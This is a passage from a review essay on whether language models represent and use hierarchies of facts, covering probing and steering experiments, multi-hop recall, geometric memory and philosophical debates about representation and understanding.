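| Right answers that stayed right | 33 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 24 of 33 |
| Wrong answers that became right | – | 16 of 49 | 11 of 49 |
| Total right | 33 | 33 | 35 |

Removing the probe subspace changed many answers but left the number of right answers the same. Removing the random subspace made nine right answers wrong but still raised the total number right by two. Checking only the answers that were originally right can make an intervention look harmful, because those answers can only get worse. The GSM8K figures have this limitation. It can't explain the whole loss in the chat model, which had fewer than 100 wrong answers that could have become right, but it makes the small difference in the R1-distilled model even less convincing.

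### Search in the text and search in the hidden states

In the tree experiments, the hidden states come from the final line, after the model has written out its reasoning. If it has already written "from 6 go up to 0, then to 5", it only needs to copy the path. The probes then measure the model's state while it writes the answer, and the search may have taken place in the text. The GSM8K vectors come from the reasoning steps, so they are more relevant to the claim about the reasoning process, but their graphs depend on another model's judgment.

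*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of evidence for internal search in a much smaller model. The model had six layers and 1.2 million weights, and was trained to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. Given a shuffled list of links, a goal and the root, it had to produce the path without any written reasoning. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

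The first layer copies each parent's name to the position of its child. The model also copies the goal to the last position, where each later layer looks up the parent of the current node. If the goal is 4 in the seven-node tree, one layer finds 3 and the next finds 5. The model climbs one level per layer in this way, for up to five levels. For longer paths, it climbs from several nodes in parallel and joins the partial paths.

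To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of each layer's lookup component with its output for a different tree. They chose trees that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal, so the replacement should have made no difference if the account was right. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five links. Unlike H-probes, which identify directions whose removal harms performance, this test identifies an algorithm.

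A general language model may not use the same algorithm as such a specialised model. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) argues that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees if it writes out the steps, so written text can replace additional layers. The R1-distilled models were trained to reason in writing, and the H-probes results are compatible with a search carried out largely in the written text. To test this directly, researchers could prevent the model from writing out its reasoning and apply the probes before it writes the first node of the path.

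### Structure in the prompt and structure in the weights

A model can find a path from 6 to 4 without storing anything about this tree in its weights, because the prompt gives the links and the model only needs a general ability to follow them. Unless the prompt states that Osaka is in Japan, the model has to get that fact from its weights. The H-probes experiments therefore can't show that models store world knowledge as a tree, even if the probes read the prompted tree correctly.

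Structure from a prompt can also appear in hidden states as a by-product. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), models read long random walks over a hidden grid of unrelated words, where each word neighbours the one before. The words' hidden states gradually took on the grid's layout. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation, in which the model looks up which words followed the current word earlier and predicts those. Some of the model's components also mix each word's vector with the previous word's. Adding each of 16 random vectors to the average of its neighbours' vectors was enough to produce the grid.

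The same mixing could affect the H-probes. In the line 6 0 5 3 4, every number after the first follows one of its neighbours in the tree. Suppose the numbers' original vectors are perpendicular and have length one, and the model adds the previous number's vector to each. Then, from the second number on, the vectors of neighbours are √2 apart and those of all other pairs are 2 apart. Mixing can separate neighbours from other nodes, but one round can't distinguish nodes two links apart from nodes three links apart.

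Copying may not fully explain the grid. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B alternating walks over a grid and a ring that used the same words, and found both shapes in separate directions of the hidden states. They then replaced late hidden states from one kind of walk with states from the other. This made the model favour neighbours from the graph that supplied the new states, including pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the prompt receiving them. But those pairs could occur in the prompt that supplied the states, so the replacement may have carried over copied predictions. A second test gives better evidence. Adding a single direction, the average difference between grid and ring states, recovered 45% of the difference between the two graphs, while random directions had almost no effect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that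 copying and inference about the structure work together.

Models may still struggle to use a structure they pick up this way. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "go to the word two places down", and asked models to apply it to a new case. Four open models did poorly, although their hidden states reflected the grid, but did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had some success when the words formed a line but failed on grids. With explicit coordinates, the two Gemini models solved nearly every case. The H-probes prompts also give the structure explicitly, so success on them does not show that a model can work out a hierarchy from scattered facts.

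Models also tend to use facts more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt than when they were learned in training. Lampinen and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities in which the name always came first. When asked to pick the name that fits a description, the model was almost never right after this training but nearly always right when the same descriptions were in the prompt. In their hierarchy of nonsense categories, putting the facts in the prompt also worked better than training for reversed statements and for conclusions that combine two facts, though by a smaller margin. A model that navigates a tree well in the prompt may therefore do much worse when the same tree is stored in its weights, where it has to recall each link before it can follow the next.

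Researchers could connect the two cases by fitting H-probes on prompted trees and then applying them to the hidden states for "Osaka", "Japan" and "Asia" in a prompt that contains no tree. If the probes placed Osaka one link from Japan and two from Asia, the model would be using similar directions for both kinds of hierarchy. Sakata and colleagues found largely different directions even for places and people, so the test may well fail. Even if it did, the model might still be able to follow the stored links.

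## Combining several stored facts

To place a small town on a continent when no sentence mentions both, a model has to recall two facts and compute

continent(country(town)).

The prompt supplies neither link, unlike the tree drawings with numbered nodes. The model can write the country before finding the continent, or it can identify the country internally and write only the answer. A model that can do the first may not be able to do the second.

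### Finding a medical code

Hospitals record diagnoses and treatments with codes that form a hierarchy. In the American system ICD-9-CM, code 57.95 stands for replacing an indwelling urinary catheter. It falls in the range 57.0 to 57.99, which is part of Chapter 11. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models find a code's meaning by working down such a hierarchy.

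The study compared eight pairs of released models. Each pair has an instruct version, which tends to answer directly, and a reasoning version, which writes out its reasoning first. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes successful ones more likely. On MedConceptsQA, the models chose the right description of a code from four options. A direct prompt asked only for the answer, while a structured prompt told the model to first recall the code's general category and how the code is built up. The table gives the accuracy for four of the pairs.

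| Pair | Instruct, direct | Instruct, structured | Reasoning, direct | Reasoning, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The structured prompt narrowed the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 from 23.7 to 7.5 percentage points. The prompt contains no medical facts, so V3's improvement must have come from knowledge in its own weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that V3 already had most of the knowledge but lacked a good way to search for it.

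The evidence for better access is strong, but it is harder to establish that models gain it by moving through a hierarchy. The structured prompt in the study's appendix also includes an instruction to examine each of the four options in turn, which could help without any hierarchy. The study also tested a prompt that asks for an explanation, which reduced the DeepSeek gap only to 15.8 points, but the template in the appendix puts the answer before the explanation. If the experiments used it in that form, the model answered before it began to explain, and the comparison can't separate the benefit of the hierarchy from the benefit of reasoning before answering.

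Reasoning before answering improves a model's accuracy even on questions that mostly need only one fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash on such questions. When they replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so part of the gain comes from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Real reasoning helped more than filler, largely because the model recalled related facts along the way. Giving the model a short list of those facts, with reasoning turned off, recovered most of the improvement.

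Naming the chapter of a medical code could work in the same way, as a cue that helps the model recall the description. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise concludes that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already encoded. The leading models it tested could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only with thinking, even though each question needed a single fact.

### Practice at searching

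Released models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on questions that it had answered wrongly and whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of text. They then tested it on facts that appear often in such text but that it had failed to recall in three attempts. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these facts from 0 to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, raised it to 0.96%. The training and test questions used different relations, so the model could not have learned the test answers during the experiment.

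The advantage came from repeated practice on answers from the current version of the model and did not require reinforcement learning. In another condition, the researchers sampled the model's own answers, fine-tuned it on the correct ones, and repeated this with fresh samples from the updated model. It reached 9.62%, compared with 2.40% when they collected samples only once. About 90% of the test facts remained inaccessible, and the questions came from PopQA, which has no hierarchy. The experiment therefore supports the claim about access but does not show that the model learned to navigate a hierarchy.

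In a third experiment, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 had to find the nearest common ancestor of two patent codes, and the number of links from the codes to that ancestor varied. Zhang and colleagues scored the paths by averaging two measures, one for naming the right ancestors and one for putting them in order. V3 scored higher when the two paths had two links in total (0.865 against 0.725), but R1 was ahead from four links on and led by 0.107 at six. Each depth had only 20 questions, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

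Codes also make it unusually easy to move up the hierarchy. A model only has to delete a digit to get from the medical code 81.36 to its parent, 81.3, but it needs a stored fact to get from Osaka to Japan. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with named categories from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. The DBpedia result is better evidence that the reasoning model can recall several links in a row, because the names don't show each category's parent.

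The researchers also compared hidden states before and after the additional training. States for questions such as "What is medical code 57.95?" changed more than states for sentences that give the answer. They interpret this as a change in how models process questions while the stored facts stay the same. The difference is small in the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, where the average cosine similarity with the original model's states was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for answers. The model doesn't need to recall an answer that is already in the sentence, so the sentence's hidden state may be weak evidence of what the weights store.

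### Identifiers that have to be memorised

Searching can only find what a model has stored, and models have stored little of many formal classifications. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the name of a concept and asked for its identifier in a public ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and their relations. In the Gene Ontology, for example, "kidney development" is GO:0001822 and "kidney morphogenesis" is GO:0060993. A model can't work out the second identifier from the first, so it has to have memorised each name with its identifier.

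The models, which included GPT-4 and the older Pythia-12B, gave the right identifier for only a small fraction of the concepts. They did better when the concept and its identifier appear together more often on the web. Bombieri and colleagues infer that models learn these pairs mainly from texts that mention them, and less from the ontologies themselves. We would expect this result if the models memorised each pair separately. But it is weak evidence about whether they know that kidney morphogenesis is related to kidney development, since a doctor may understand both concepts without knowing either identifier.

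The two studies' tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. A model that cannot recall what 57.95 means can still choose correctly if it has learned that codes beginning with 57 concern the bladder and only one of the four options does. A model that must produce an exact identifier has no options to eliminate. Bombieri and colleagues' test included about 11,500 codes from ICD-10, a later version of the medical classification, and these codes do reflect a hierarchy. Asking models for the chapter, then the range, then the exact code would show whether working down the tree retrieves codes that direct recall misses.

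### Texas between Dallas and Austin

When a model answers without writing anything first, it has to look up both facts while the prompt passes through its layers. The layers run in a fixed order, so the model has to find the first fact before it reaches a layer that can supply the second. If it works out at layer 20 that Osaka is in Japan, but only layer 10 can supply Japan's continent, it can't look up the continent because layer 10 has already run.

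*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines a case in which the two lookups appear to succeed. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that respond to recognisable things. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for capitals, raised the probability of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

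This intervention shows more than the steering experiments on Paris, which edited the country and then checked the country. Here the researchers edited the state, which the prompt never names, and the answer changed to the new state's capital. A model with only a stored link from Dallas to Austin would still have answered Austin.

The analysis also found a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. This is unsurprising, since the two cities often appear together in text. Both paths favour the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which path mattered more. A model could also have learned "capital of the state containing" as a single relation, and would then need neither an intermediate step nor a stored link for each pair of cities. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models use separate steps or one combined relation.

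Finding Texas in the hidden states would not by itself show that the model uses it to reach the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which models retrieved the intermediate item correctly, but their higher layers often did not use it.

### Russ, Hay and the city of Showing

A model tested on invented facts can't have already stored a shortcut from the first item to the last. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. In one training example, Russ is married to Hay, and in another, Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

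The data contained 693 such chains. For 450 of them, it also included the two-step question with its answer, both with and without written reasoning, to teach the models the type of task. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts. On these held-out chains, the models recalled the single facts and did well when they could write down the spouse's name. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure the probability of the correct city in two models, and in both it was hardly higher than that of a city taken from another question.

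Balesni and colleagues first suspected that the model stored the two facts in the wrong order across its layers. If models stored facts at random depths, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so this problem alone should not reduce accuracy to chance. To test the idea, they trained Llama on the first facts by changing only its lower layers, and on the second facts by changing only the layers above those. They also trained a middle layer to represent the spouse when the question mentioned her only indirectly. Neither change gave Llama the missing ability.

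The same models could combine facts under other conditions. They had learned who created Python in their original training. After fine-tuning taught them that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, they often answered correctly when asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. They also succeeded when the two invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that language models can't reason in two steps without writing them out.

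The model may succeed with Python because its original training repeated the fact about Python's creator in many forms, leading it to store that fact at several depths. It could then combine a newly learned fact about Kevin with one of those copies. If so, a model's ability to combine two facts would depend on how it learned each of them, as well as on knowing both.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure in an artificial population of 100,000 people. The models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for held-out individuals they rarely gave the friend's birthday in one step. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) proposes a way around this failure.

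These results are consistent with those of Sobotka and colleagues, because a model can generalise over categories and still fail to follow a chain of two facts. It can extend a property from "bisder" to its sibling "ruper" without a second lookup if the two have similar vectors. There is no particular reason to expect similar vectors for Russ and Hay, and even if they were similar, that would not supply Hay's birthplace when the question is about Russ.

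Looped transformers may solve the problem of layer order. They pass the hidden states through the same layers several times, so a fact that comes too early in one pass is available again in the next. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) used probes to follow a small model through a chain of stored facts. In one transition, the score for the current item rose from 0.05 to 0.63 in the third loop and fell to 0.42 by the fifth, while the score for the next item rose from almost zero to 0.40. The model began to represent the next item while it still represented the current one. We would expect this if the model retrieves the items in sequence, but this is a selected example, and the scores don't show that the model needs the intermediate item.

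### A map built from local links

A model may be able to reach the end of a chain of facts without following it step by step. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorise the links of a large graph and found that the models' vectors also came to reflect relations between nodes that no training example connected.

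In their graph, many separate paths of equal length lead out from a root. In a small geographical version, the root would be the world, with one path leading through Asia and Japan to Osaka and another through Europe and France to Lyon. The model learned every link between neighbours, in both directions. For some of the paths, it also learned to name the first node after the root when given the last, such as "Asia" for "Osaka". The test used the other paths, for which it had seen only the links. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, its accuracy at naming the first node reached 100% in some cases.

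This is surprising if the model stores its links as separate associations. In that account, every item has a vector roughly perpendicular to all the others, and a table of weights W records which items are linked:

score(u, v) = u · Wv, with W = Σ a bᵀ over all linked pairs (a, b).

The score is high for Osaka and Japan but zero for Osaka and Asia. To get from one end of a path to the other, the model would have to apply the table once for every link. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that a model should almost never learn this procedure if it is trained only on the final answer, because a nearly correct procedure does no better in training than a completely wrong one.

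The alternative, which they call geometric memory, puts the links into the vectors themselves, so that the score is simply u · v. A calculation that is not in the paper shows how this can connect items that no example links. For the chain Osaka–Japan–Asia, write a table with 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. Its largest eigenvalue is √2, and the eigenvector gives Osaka, Japan and Asia the values ½, 1/√2 and ½. If the vectors keep only this pattern, the scores are

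Osaka and Japan: √2 × ½ × 1/√2 = 0.50,

Osaka and Asia: √2 × ½ × ½ = 0.35.

If we leave out the root, the chain Lyon–France–Europe gets its own coordinate, so the score between Osaka and Europe is 0. Choosing between Asia and Europe for Osaka then takes a single comparison, however long the path is. The months that never appeared together ended up in order in a similar way. The leading eigenvectors carry this wider information because they also dominate when we multiply the table by itself, which counts routes of two or more links.

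The vectors took on this arrangement even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the model only on single links, with no paths. They also showed that the model didn't need the arrangement to memorise the links, since small networks with fixed vectors could store them as separate associations. This took about two training steps, compared with about 100 for the geometric arrangement. The researchers trace the effect to the mathematics of training in a simpler network, but they leave the cause in transformers open.

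A network trained only on single links can therefore still end up with vectors from which the larger structure can be read, so memorising and organising are less opposed than the account of isolated links suggests. But this structure alone wasn't enough for the models to answer questions about whole paths. They needed further training on some paths before they could name the first node on others.

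Closeness on such a map also doesn't show how two items are related. The graph has only one kind of link, so the model never has to distinguish between relations. On a map of real associations, Dallas might be closer to Houston than to Austin, and only the relation "capital of" picks out Austin. Noroozizadeh and colleagues add that geometric memory is approximate and might suggest links that don't exist. Since each vector takes part in many relations, changing one fact could also disturb others, which may partly explain why the effects of editing a model's weights spread so irregularly.

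It is still puzzling that Balesni and colleagues' models did so badly. Russ, Hay and Showing form a chain like Osaka, Japan and Asia, so Russ and Showing should move closer together as a model memorises the links. However, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained their models from scratch and found that the models needed links in both directions to learn large graphs, whereas the questions about Russ and Hay ran only forwards. Adding reversed questions, such as "Who was born in Showing?", would test whether the missing reverse links explain the failure.

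### New combinations of familiar operations

Finding the capital of the state that contains a given city takes two different operations, and a model may have learned each one without having seen them combined. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied this with grammar instead of facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to transform sentences, for example by making them passive or turning them into questions. Some training examples applied two transformations in a row, and the researchers then tested the model on new combinations of familiar transformations.

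| Task | Exact answers | Answers sharing at least 80% of the words |
|---|---|---|
| One transformation | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Two, in a familiar pairing | 0% | 87.0% |
| The same, with the first result supplied | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| Two, in a new pairing | 0% | 45.8% |
| The same, with the first result supplied | 4.9% | 9.9% |

The 0% for new pairings can't show a failure to generalise, because the model also scored 0% on pairings it had practised. Sharing words is too lenient a measure, because a model that never formed the question would still pass. "The makeup was applied for the photoshoot by the artist" and "Was the makeup applied for the photoshoot by the artist?" contain the same words.

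The comparison is clearer in the rows where the researchers supplied the first result. There the model scored 82.7% on familiar pairings and 4.9% on new ones. A second version, trained on examples without the intermediate sentences, scored 74.4% and 8.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model fine-tuned on a small amount of data can't flexibly recombine what it has learned. But once the model has the first result, only one transformation remains, and it performs single transformations almost perfectly. Part of the difficulty may therefore be understanding an unfamiliar label for the pair. Asking for the two transformations in separate prompts would show how much of the difficulty comes from the label.

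A linear method could distinguish the types of transformation almost perfectly from the model's hidden states. The model could also carry out each operation when asked, but it mostly failed to use two of them together in a pairing it had not been trained on.

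## Whether a hierarchy that a model uses would amount to understanding

Suppose a model could reliably combine the facts it has stored, so that anything it learned about Japan carried over to Osaka. Two researchers could agree on every detail of how it does this and still disagree about whether it understands where Osaka is. Experiments can establish what structure a model uses, but whether using it amounts to knowledge or understanding also depends on what those words mean, and philosophers disagree about that.

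### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from an idea many philosophers share, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and match each with a kind of mechanism that researchers have found inside networks.

At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing through one internal direction, called a feature. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to phrases like "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and to pictures, and it reached its strongest values only for that bridge. When researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model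 answered that it was the bridge.

State-of-the-world understanding adds contingent connections, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and the ability to track a situation as it changes. Othello-GPT, a small language model, learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Linear probes could read every square of the board from its hidden states once researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When researchers edited the hidden states to change a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

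The top tier, principled understanding, requires a general procedure that covers many cases. Here the evidence comes from a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 gives 13. It first memorised its training examples, and only after about 10,000 passes through them did it solve new ones. By then it treated numbers as angles on a circle of 113 steps. In simplified form, its score for a possible answer c to a + b is

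Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k runs over five frequencies. For 55 + 71 the score is highest at c = 13, because 126 steps go once round the circle and end there. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 12 would score 0.998 out of 1, which is hardly worse than 13. A faster rotation separates the two: with k = 40, a value chosen here for illustration, 12 scores −0.61.

### The tier that a category tree could reach

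Beckmann and Queloz count the link from "cat" to "mammal" as conceptual, because being a mammal is part of what defines a cat. They count the link from the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco as factual. By this division, Sakata and colleagues' results on organisms are evidence about concepts and their results on places are evidence about facts, although the same kind of linear map recovers both. Beckmann and Queloz think that the same layers store both kinds of link, and acknowledge that philosophers dispute how sharp the distinction is.

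A direction for "part of Japan" that responds to unseen cities and changes the model's answer is reasonable evidence of conceptual understanding in their sense. Unlike the bridge feature, however, it has not been shown to be specific to its concept, and it may respond just as strongly to sushi or Toyota.

The middle tier's standard is easy to meet for facts that don't change. Beckmann and Queloz describe an idealised case in which a single large weight connects the feature for the bridge to a feature for being in San Francisco. That weight is a memorised association. A model with separate links from Osaka to Japan and to Asia would also qualify, even if changing the first link didn't affect the second. Othello-GPT meets a higher standard. In a version trained on championship games, the predicted move depended on squares far from the move itself, so the model was combining its information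 about different squares. Organised knowledge of places would require a similar dependence between links.

Principled understanding of a hierarchy would require an inheritance procedure that works for any item: find its category, find what holds of the category, and conclude that it holds of the item. Such a procedure could use a readable tree, but a model can have the tree without having the procedure. Anthropic's experiment with Texas and California found something like this procedure for state capitals. Balesni and colleagues' models, however, failed on Russ and Hay, which shows that they had no procedure that worked for all their stored facts.

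### Harding's criteria applied to "part of Japan"

Calling a direction "part of Japan" already assumes that it represents something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for testing such claims, based on conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept. She considers a system that performs a task, and the pattern of activations that its earlier layers pass on to its later ones. This pattern represents a property of the input if

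- it carries information about the property,
- the system uses this information to perform the task, and
- a particular activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation and not as a strict definition.

For "part of Japan", the task is to complete sentences such as "Osaka is part of", and the property is the country a place belongs to. Sakata and colleagues' results on unseen branches show that the hidden states contain information about that country. Steering provides only some evidence that the model uses this information, because the model may not normally rely on the direction a researcher adds. A more direct test would remove only the country information from the hidden state for "Osaka" and check whether the model can still complete the sentence.

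Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers also want to explain a model's mistakes. In her example, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. Broadly, she calls an activation incorrect if the later layers, using it as they usually do, process the input as though it had a label it doesn't have.

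We know little about whether "part of Japan" can be wrong in this sense. Sakata and colleagues removed every fact that a model got wrong, and those facts were the most natural candidates for misrepresentation. Readout errors, such as placing Leping in India, don't count because the model itself had answered correctly. To find misrepresentations, a researcher could collect towns that the model places in the wrong country and check whether their hidden states point towards that country. If correcting the hidden state also corrected the answer, the representation would explain the mistake.

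The possibility of error also helps to determine what the direction represents. Suppose the hidden state for "sushi" points strongly along it. This is an error if the direction means "part of Japan", but correct if it means "associated with Japan". The two meanings have to differ in how the later layers use the direction. The model is making a mistake if it goes on to treat sushi as a place, but not if it only becomes more likely to mention Japan.

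Yetman (2025), in *Representation in Large Language Models*, accepts similar conditions for information and use but leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* considers the possibility of error essential but doubts that language models meet this condition. To count as an error, a state has to be wrong by the system's own standard, not just by an interpreter's. If many web pages wrongly placed a town in Japan, a model that did the same would be predicting text well, so it is hard to see in what sense it would have failed.

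### Words that lead only to other words

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more general form of this worry in 2020, arguing that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells an older thought experiment by Stevan Harnad that illustrates the argument. A learner who knows no language receives a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner can look up any string of characters and find further strings, but nothing connects any of them to the world. A category tree would not help, because the learner could work out that one string always belongs under another without discovering that both refer to animals.

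The planted taxonomy makes this argument stronger than it was in 2020. Sobotka and colleagues' models extended a property from "bisder" to "ruper", although neither word refers to anything. They behaved as we would want a model that had learned about robins and sparrows to behave. So even a perfect score on property induction can't show that a model's words are about birds. Ruyant reaches a compatible view by a different argument in *What do Large Language Models Represent*, concluding that these models represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers construct, and don't directly represent the world.

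Coelho Mollo and Millière reply by distinguishing five kinds of grounding, or ways in which a representation can get its meaning. A tree of categories provides relational grounding, which connects representations with one another. They agree with the critics that this is not enough, and that the argument depends on referential grounding, which connects a representation with the thing it stands for. In a summary of the version published in 2026, they give two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying this information helped the system succeed.

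A model's hidden state for "Osaka" is linked to the city through people who lived there or read about it and then wrote the texts the model learned from. Most people know about quarks and ancient cities in a similarly indirect way, but a language model learns about everything this way. Developers also fine-tune chatbots to give accurate answers. Whether an answer about Osaka is accurate depends on the real city, so this training selects for internal states that carry information about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that training a model to predict text can sometimes be enough to select for such states, most plausibly in restricted domains such as board games.

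Their account also offers an answer to the puzzle about error. If fine-tuning selected a state because it helped the model give true answers, then placing a town in the wrong country is a failure by the standard of the model's own training, even if many web pages make the same mistake. This answer does not apply to Sobotka and colleagues' models, which had no fine-tuning for accuracy, so only the more tentative argument is available for them.

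*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. They evidently can in the case of "bisder", so grounding isn't needed to explain that success. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, Wolfgang Stegemann points out that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they claim only that a model's states can be about the world and explicitly deny that having such states entails having a mind or understanding language.

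### Predicting well without the underlying law

Even setting aside the question of reference, one can doubt that models understand. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, ask whether a model that predicts its data well generalises by the law that produced them. Planetary orbits obey Newton's laws, but a model could predict where a planet will be next without learning those laws, by continuing the curve of its past positions without representing anything that corresponds to force.

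Their inductive bias probe repeatedly fits a model to small artificial datasets that are consistent with the supposed law, then tests how the model extrapolates from them. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read anything from the model's vectors. If the model has learned the law, its extrapolations should follow it. For places, a researcher could give every country a random value of an invented property, teach the model the values for a few cities, and ask about other cities in the same countries. Over hundreds of such assignments, the guesses would show whether the model generalises by country or by something else, such as the spelling of names. Sobotka and colleagues' test is similar, but its tree can't separate the effect of category from that of similarity.

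This seriously challenges the inference from a readable tree, because a model may pass the probing and steering tests without tending to generalise along the tree.

Beckmann and Queloz concede that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very different quality that work in parallel. Near the end of a game, for instance, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough. They also cite research on syllogisms, the simplest form of category inheritance. A circuit in the models processes the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to content can overwhelm it. The models are more likely to accept the argument that all apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, and therefore all apples are fruits than the equally valid argument that all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions,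 and therefore some apples are institutions. Even when researchers find a circuit that follows the hierarchy, they still have to find out how often it determines the answer.

### The standard that people meet

Human category judgments would not meet some of these demands. Sloman found that people hesitate to extend a new property of birds to penguins, and Murphy and colleagues found that volunteers avoided reasoning through a hierarchy when they could. If people had to apply strict inheritance, unaffected by similarity or typicality, to understand what a bird is, many would not understand it. So a model's preference for typical members is not a good reason to deny that it understands.

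Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts, but they argue that people can also override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. This is worth testing by asking people and models twice whether penguins have a certain property. The second question would add that penguins are birds and that every bird, without exception, has the property. If people then stopped hesitating and a model did not, the model would lack an ability that people have, even if both gave the same answers the first time.

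In TAXI, people did much better than the model at working out what follows if a cobra is a dog. This existing comparison is less informative because it covers only nineteen people and one small model from 2023.

There is still good reason to ask for more evidence from a model than from a person who gives the same answers. Language models can memorise vast amounts of text, so behaviour that would indicate understanding in a person may only reflect memorisation in a model. This justifies testing models on invented items and examining their internal states, but not requiring them to be free of shortcuts that people also use.

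### Disagreements that would survive more evidence

*Machine understanding* (2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and discusses how to specify all three. Much of the dispute over category trees becomes testable when researchers do this. For example, "Does the model understand geography?" has no clear answer, but researchers can test whether a particular model, without writing out its reasoning, applies what it learns about Japan to Japanese cities.

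Some disagreements would remain even if a model passed every test of inheritance, including those with invented items and those where category and similarity conflict. Such results would remove Vafa and colleagues' concern as far as category trees go, because that concern is about how a model generalises. Beckmann and Queloz would have strong evidence for principled understanding, provided that shortcuts did not often override the procedure. But Bender and Koller's argument would be unaffected whether the model passed or failed, because it concerns what any system can learn from text alone.

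The dispute about reference is partly empirical. Researchers could compare a model's hidden states for places before and after fine-tuning for accuracy, to test whether the training strengthened the states that carry correct information. Coelho Mollo and Millière would take a positive result as support for their claim that the states refer to those places. A critic who thinks training cannot give a state meaning could accept the result and still deny that the states refer to the places.
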